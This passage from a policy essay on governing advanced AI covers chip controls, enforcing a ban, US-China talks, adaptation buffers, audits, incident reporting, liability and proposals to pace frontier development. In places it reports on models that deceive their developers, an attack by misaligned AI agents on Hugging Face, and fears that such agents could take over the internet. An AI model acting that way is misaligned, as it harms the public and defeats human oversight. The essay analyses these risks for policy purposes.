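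Smugglers also supplied chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips had all been H100s in one place, they could have completed a training run of 10^25 operations in about two days.

But the controls did slow Chinese companies down. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was a lack of advanced chips rather than money. The controls also had a more limited aim than a ban would, and the United States applied them inconsistently. In December 2025, for example, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. An agreement that China itself supported might leak less, since Chinese officials would have a reason to catch smugglers.

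Over time, such controls can weaken the advantage they depend on. Chinese companies now have a strong reason to design and manufacture their own chips, and American officials can't track chips that never leave China. Sanders's data-centre bill would go further and block exports of key computing hardware to any country without comparable AI laws. Nearly every American ally currently lacks such laws, and these countries might respond by passing them or by looking for other suppliers.

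### Would open-weight models defeat a ban?

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If the United States stopped its own companies from developing advanced AI and nothing else changed, foreign developers could therefore catch up within months and release their models for anyone to download.

But this lag exists in a world without a ban. The companies that make the best open-weight models also train them with large numbers of chips, and some copy methods or answers from closed models. An international agreement that stopped every large training run would therefore stop most progress in open-weight models too. People could still improve existing models in small ways, and the draft treaty's limit on further training would be hard to enforce against someone with a few chips at home.

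Large-scale training might also move out of data centres. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect coordinated computers on three continents to train a model, INTELLECT-1, with about 6 × 10^22 operations. That is less than 1 per cent of the American threshold. The computers also had to exchange data over the internet, where investigators might notice it. Scaling this up in secret would be slow and difficult, but perhaps not impossible.

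### Can a leaky ban still help?

Advocates of a ban point out that it could delay a dangerous system even if some people evaded it. Suppose a secret project has a hundredth of the computing power that the leading companies use today. If efficiency tripled each year, the project would need about four years to match what those companies can do now, or about two and a half years if efficiency rose sixfold each year. Whether that delay improves safety depends on how people use it.

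The strongest objection is that the developers who evade a ban may be the least careful. Suppose that without a ban, somebody is certain to build a superintelligence within 20 years, with a 20 per cent chance of losing control of it. Suppose also that a ban reduces the chance that anyone builds one to a third, but the remaining builders are reckless and lose control half the time. The total risk of losing control then falls from 20 to about 17 per cent. If the reckless builders lost control 80 per cent of the time, the total risk would rise to about 27 per cent.

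A ban helps if it reduces the chance that superintelligence is built by a larger factor than it increases the chance of losing control of it once built. This explains much of the disagreement about enforcement. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even careful developers would almost certainly lose control of a superintelligence, so reckless ones could not do much worse. Someone who expects careful developers to succeed 95 per cent of the time has good reason to fear that a ban would leave the work to less careful ones.

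The same problem arises when one company stops voluntarily and its rivals carry on. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced shortly before Sanders's December speech that the company was halting development of its most advanced models.

Enforcement could also give governments too much power, especially as the threshold falls. If it had to fall as quickly as in the right-hand column of the efficiency table, inspectors would be monitoring individual servers within about four years. Governments would also decide who may use the remaining large data centres, and could favour their own militaries or companies that support them. Publishing the rules and letting courts review inspectors' decisions would reduce this danger, but courts would find it difficult to check a treaty that relied on secret intelligence.

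### Would the United States and China agree?

A country that bans superintelligence on its own risks falling behind one that doesn't. Casar told Roll Call that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would require the United States to seek such an agreement. It would also use export controls to stop superintelligence from being developed elsewhere, according to *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the Orlando Advocate's reprint of his and Sanders's announcement.

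Under any agreement, inspectors would have to catch cheating before it succeeded. Suppose a secret project needs 12 months to build a dangerous system. If inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of discovering it each month, the project has about a 7 per cent chance of finishing undetected. If their monthly chance is only 5 per cent, that rises to 54 per cent. The other parties to the agreement would also need a convincing response. Yudkowsky and Soares think governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that breaks the rules if nothing else works, but threatening to do that to a nuclear power could itself start a catastrophic war.

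Miotti argues that superintelligence would threaten every country, including the one that built it. If leaders in Washington and Beijing believed this, neither would expect to gain anything by cheating, and an agreement could hold even with fairly weak inspections. But if they saw superintelligence as a weapon they could control, each would be tempted to cheat and would suspect the other of doing so.

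Trump has mostly talked about advanced AI as something to win. In September 2026 he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he said that whoever wins the race for superintelligence wins overall. Vice President J.D. Vance has been more cautious, telling AI companies that "if you're building Frankenstein, stop".

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington later that month. According to Axios, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November. Incident reports could build some trust, but they don't limit what either country can train. On 29 September, Trump promised never to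 "stifle" AI.

The Chinese government has supported international cooperation on AI and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, but it objects to American chip controls, which it sees as an attempt to hold China back. In early September, according to Forkast, China and the United States both endorsed the G20's Carolina Principles, which advise governments not to create new regulators specifically for AI. A ban like the one in the draft treaty would require the two governments to do almost the opposite, by opening their data centres to inspectors and creating an organisation to supervise them.

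## Can restrictions buy time for defences?

A restriction that eventually fails can still be useful if people use the delay to prepare. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced AI models and its wide availability. Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, accepts that AI could make it much easier to hack a power grid or release a new pathogen. But she doubts that governments could keep such abilities from spreading for long.

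Toner's reason is that any given AI ability gets cheaper over time. Governments can always find the companies training the most capable models, because those models always need enormous computing power. But the ability to help a novice make smallpox is expensive only at first. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming computer a couple of years later.

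Toner would therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability a little and work hard on defences in the meantime. Governments could train the staff of power and water companies, plan for recovery after a major cyberattack, screen DNA orders and stockpile protective equipment. Toner says she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these only as examples.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by waiting longer before they release open-weight models, and researchers can lengthen it by predicting a dangerous capability sooner, so that preparation starts earlier. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. The randomised trial with mid-2025 models later found no clear benefit for novices in the laboratory. A warning that comes too early still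 leaves more time to stockpile masks, but a government that gets several such warnings may stop paying for the masks.

Toner doesn't apply her argument to loss of control. She writes that people have long experience of adapting when new tools fall into the wrong hands, but none with machines more capable than themselves. She also admits that the buffer could disappear if a new technique suddenly made already downloaded models much better at hacking.

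### What has to happen in four months?

A delay by itself only postpones harm. It reduces harm only if someone recognises the dangerous capability early, defenders get access to it or at least a warning, and they finish their work before the capability spreads. The defences also have to keep working afterwards.

Suppose a new model can find a serious flaw in software that 1,000 hospitals use, and open-weight models catch up after 120 days, about the four-month lag Epoch AI estimated. Defenders take 30 days to find and confirm the flaw, and the software's maker takes another 14 to write a patch. From day 44, half of the remaining unpatched hospitals install the patch every 90 days, close to the three months Moody's found typical. The table shows how many hospitals are still unpatched when attackers get the capability.

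| Length of the buffer | Half install every 90 days | Half install every 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 120 days | 557 | 310 |
| 180 days | 351 | 123 |
| 365 days | 84 | 7 |

The four-month buffer protects nearly half of the hospitals. Another two months of restriction would protect about 200 more, but installing patches twice as fast would protect about 250 more without further restriction.

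The result also depends on whom the restriction keeps out. If defenders couldn't use the model for the first 60 days either, the patch wouldn't be ready until day 104, and 884 hospitals would still be exposed on day 120. Optimists' main fear about restriction is that it will delay defenders in this way, and in this case they would be right. The example also somewhat overstates the defenders' advantage, because attackers can study the patch and may not need the new model.

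### Giving defenders the first turn

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to selected defenders before everyone else, including attackers. Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far, and its partners found flaws much faster than maintainers fixed them.

Something similar happened in early 2008, when the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that directs computers to websites. He told software makers in secret, and they released patches together on 8 July. The details leaked about two weeks later, before he had planned to publish them. Among people who tested their connection on his website, the share who were vulnerable fell from 86 per cent just after the patches came out to 52 per cent in late July. These people weren't a random sample, but the figures suggest that a few companies can write a patch in secret far more easily than millions of users can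 install it.

Someone also has to decide who counts as a defender. A company choosing its own partners will tend to pick large customers, and a small town's water plant may not hear about the programme. Public agencies could reserve places for such organisations and pay for technicians to help them.

### Thresholds and audits

A threshold rule requires a developer to have specified safeguards in place before its model passes a specified level of ability. The rule is meant to stop companies from adding protection only after the first attack.

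There is reasonable evidence that some of the safeguards work. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that 86 per cent of its automated attempts to extract forbidden information from an unprotected model succeeded, compared with 4.4 per cent when filters checked the questions and answers. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and such filters do not protect a model that people can download and modify. There is much less evidence that thresholds make companies add safeguards in time. So far, companies have set most thresholds for themselves and can change them, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

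Illinois's SB 315 and the proposed FRONTIER Act both rely on independent audits, which address the problem of unverified claims. OpenAI's repairs show why audits might help. The company could resume training without anyone outside it having to confirm that the repairs had worked.

The best evidence on audits comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private firms to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a randomised experiment there, published in 2013. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for one pollutant, when the true figure was 59 per cent. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their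 pollution.

An AI audit law could therefore achieve very little if developers chose and paid their own auditors. Auditing a model is also harder than measuring smoke, because nobody has agreed on what a safe result looks like. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports audits but doubts that they will have much force. He says AI companies that promised evaluators the same access as employees have not fully provided it, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

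Companies also worry about having to satisfy many different laws. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal AI law should override state rules because complying with a different set in each state is costly and confusing. This is a good argument against requiring 50 versions of the same audit, but it is weaker if the federal law requires less than the state laws it replaces.

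### Incident reports

Incident reporting helps companies avoid repeating each other's mistakes. The strongest evidence is aviation's long record of learning from near misses, though airlines also had independent investigators and binding rules.

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether it had to be reported would depend on how officials interpret the deception clause. A law modelled on aviation would also require reports of near misses, though companies still couldn't report incidents they hadn't noticed.

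### Liability and insurance

Liability addresses the separate problem that a developer can save money by doing less on safety while other people bear the risk. It doesn't require officials to predict the harm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants companies to remain liable even when they comply with new safety rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Otherwise, a company would have no financial reason to fix a danger the rules missed.

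A start-up worth $100 million that causes $10 billion of damage can pay for only 1 per cent of it. Compulsory insurance would cover more of the damage and give insurers a reason to inspect the developer. In the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler company inspected boilers before insuring them, and its engineers promoted safer designs. But the company could learn from hundreds of explosions, each of which destroyed one building. No insurer has comparable data on AI catastrophes, and none could pay for one that struck everywhere at once. Liability and insurance therefore look useful for ordinary accidents but weak against the rare catastrophes that worry advocates of precaution.

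### Preparing to regulate later

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argue that governments should put few burdens on AI companies now but develop the ability to regulate them competently later. They recommend building strong institutions by recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and information-sharing, and writing flexible legal powers.

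The two make four assumptions:

1. There is a real chance that AI will change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to manage it.
3. A technology with such large military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the necessary institutions takes years.

Like Sunstein, they reject strict precaution because it ignores the harm a rule may do, which could be greater than the harm it prevents. They also oppose writing detailed rules in advance, because governments predict technology badly and find it hard to undo rules. For example, Congress passed a law on home audio recording in 1992, and personal computers soon made most of it obsolete. But they don't accept permissionless innovation either, since hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons.

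The "radical" part is that Winter and Bullock would spend almost unlimited public money on preparation, even on measures with a 95 per cent chance of being useless, because the stakes are so high. The same reasoning would justify almost any project with a small chance of helping, so a government couldn't use it to decide which experts to hire first.

A more serious objection is that governments may miss the moment to act. Winter and Bullock cite this danger as a reason to build institutions early, but it also threatens the later part of their plan. Officials who want clear evidence before restricting a model may get it only from an attack. If an agency took two months to test a model, two to decide and one to defend its decision in court, a four-month buffer would be over before the restriction began. Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance which test results would trigger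 which restrictions.

Their plan does address a real weakness. The US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release, so it could already act fast, but it lacked a public standard and a convincing technical explanation. Better institutions could have provided both.

Winter and Bullock also think their plan is more realistic than a moratorium, which they considered politically impossible in the near future. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects them to push for AI legislation, which Trump can still veto.

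### Proposals to slow the frontier

Amodei wants to slow the development of new capabilities as well as prepare for them. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that a similar but more capable group might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

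He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Today's models are far more informative, and he believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with countries such as China. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected the idea, and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

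On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a possible law. Its main elements are:

- Developers would assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Independent evaluators would have the same access as a company's employees.
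- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors.
- The government could stop the training or use of models that passed certain levels of ability without matching safeguards.

The waiting period matters more as AI speeds up model development. If each generation of models takes six months to build, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by half. If AI cut the building time to almost nothing, the same wait would allow only about four generations a year. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted voluntarily, would allow 26. But the rule doesn't limit how much more capable each generation can be.

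Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Some news reports called this a halt, but Amodei describes stopping or pausing AI development as "infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that six weeks is substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay looks smaller beside METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, a company moving at that speed would still achieve almost 1.8 times as much in a year as before.

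A larger difficulty is that American companies, Amodei says, are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so they can't give up a year or two without losing their lead unless China slows down as well. He hopes to slow China down with tighter controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and remote access to data centres, but it might take an agreement.

Slowing the leading AI companies can also shorten the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread. Suppose these companies delay a model by six weeks while developers of open-weight models keep to their own schedule. The new capability appears six weeks later but spreads on the same date as before, so defenders have about two and a half months to work with it instead of four. This wouldn't happen if the open-weight developers relied on copying the leaders, because they would be delayed too.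 Slowing the leaders is therefore better suited to reducing the risk of loss of control, where researchers need time before a capability exists, than the risk of misuse, where defenders need time to use the capability before it spreads.

### OpenAI's limits

OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could change as safety techniques and people's abilities improve. Before a model crossed each threshold, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. For the first threshold, the developer would mainly have to show that people could reliably monitor the model's behaviour. Altman and Brockman don't give a number for any limit or say who would enforce the limits.

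OpenAI suggests perplexity, alongside other tests, as a common yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text, and lower scores are better. A model that gives each correct token a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4.

Perplexity is an awkward measure for comparing rival companies' models. Suppose two models each give the correct phrase a one-in-16 chance, but one splits the phrase into two tokens and the other into four. Their perplexities are 4 and 2, although they predicted the phrase equally well. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist at OpenAI, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published so far. A company could officially stay within a perplexity limit while its model became much more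 capable, so regulators would have to rely mainly on the other tests.

### Too weak, or too convenient?

Sanders and Casar, who want to ban superintelligence, think pacing is far too weak. Sanders compared AI development to racing towards a cliff, where a driver should brake and not just ease off the accelerator. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from becoming dramatically faster than it is today, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. His point has some support, because the waiting period would still allow four large steps a year, which could be very fast. But Amodei's last principle would let a government stop training altogether, so the plan's strength depends on where officials set the thresholds.

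Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They fear that approving models one by one would lead to "safety-washing or regulatory capture", with companies continuing much as before but with official approval. This is a strong argument against relying on tests alone, but it doesn't show that a ban would do better, because officials enforcing a ban on superintelligence would also have to judge what a model could do.

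Other critics think the rules would protect the companies proposing them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called Amodei's vision a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026)). The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam argues that large developers could write rules that shut out newcomers who can't afford large legal teams (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, claims that the evaluators would come from organisations with close ties to Anthropic.

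Exempting small developers would answer part of this criticism. A $10 million audit is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but half for one that takes in $20 million. But a newcomer would still face the full cost just as it began to threaten the leaders. The Gujarat experiment suggests that evaluators would be less lenient if someone other than the developer assigned and paid them.

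Charlie Bullock, who helped write *Radical Optionality*, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have supported was an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. He says it would be easy to test Anthropic's commitment by writing the law Amodei describes and seeing whether the company publicly supports it.

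### How could a government measure resilience?

A government that plans to rely on resilience needs to know how resilient the country is. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring three things. Vulnerability covers the background conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy dependence on digital services. Coping capacity covers what a country can use straight after a shock, including emergency staff, medical stockpiles and, for cyberattacks, organisations' ability to install patches quickly. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training security specialists and screening DNA orders.

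They tried the method on Australia with public data and found gaps, for example in its stockpiles for health emergencies. They didn't try to score the country, and found it hard to judge whether it was resilient enough because they had no defined ideal to compare it with. They also found no cybersecurity index with useful detail. Much of their other data came from rankings, and a country can rank above its neighbours while still being badly prepared.

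The Global Health Security Index shows that a preparedness ranking can mislead. In 2019 it ranked the United States first and Britain second in the world for pandemic preparedness, and both then had very high death rates from COVID-19. Ledesma and colleagues found in 2023 that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths after adjusting for age and under-reporting, but the United States remained a clear exception. It is easier to count laboratories and written plans than to predict whether leaders will use them or the public will cooperate.

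Simons and colleagues adapted the framework to companies and tried it on Microsoft's public documents. They warn that talk of resilience can shift responsibility for a risk from the companies that create it to the people who have to live with it. An assessment should therefore record whether each defence exists and who pays for it.

Drills would be better evidence than documents. A government could pick a serious flaw from the past year and count how many hospitals and water plants had patched it after four months. It could also disconnect a hospital's main records system in a planned exercise and time how long staff took to restore it from backups. If most organisations missed the deadline, the government would know the current buffer was too short and could pay for faster patching or ask developers to delay wider access. Such drills would be weak evidence of how well organisations could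 handle an AI system that adapted to their defences as it attacked.
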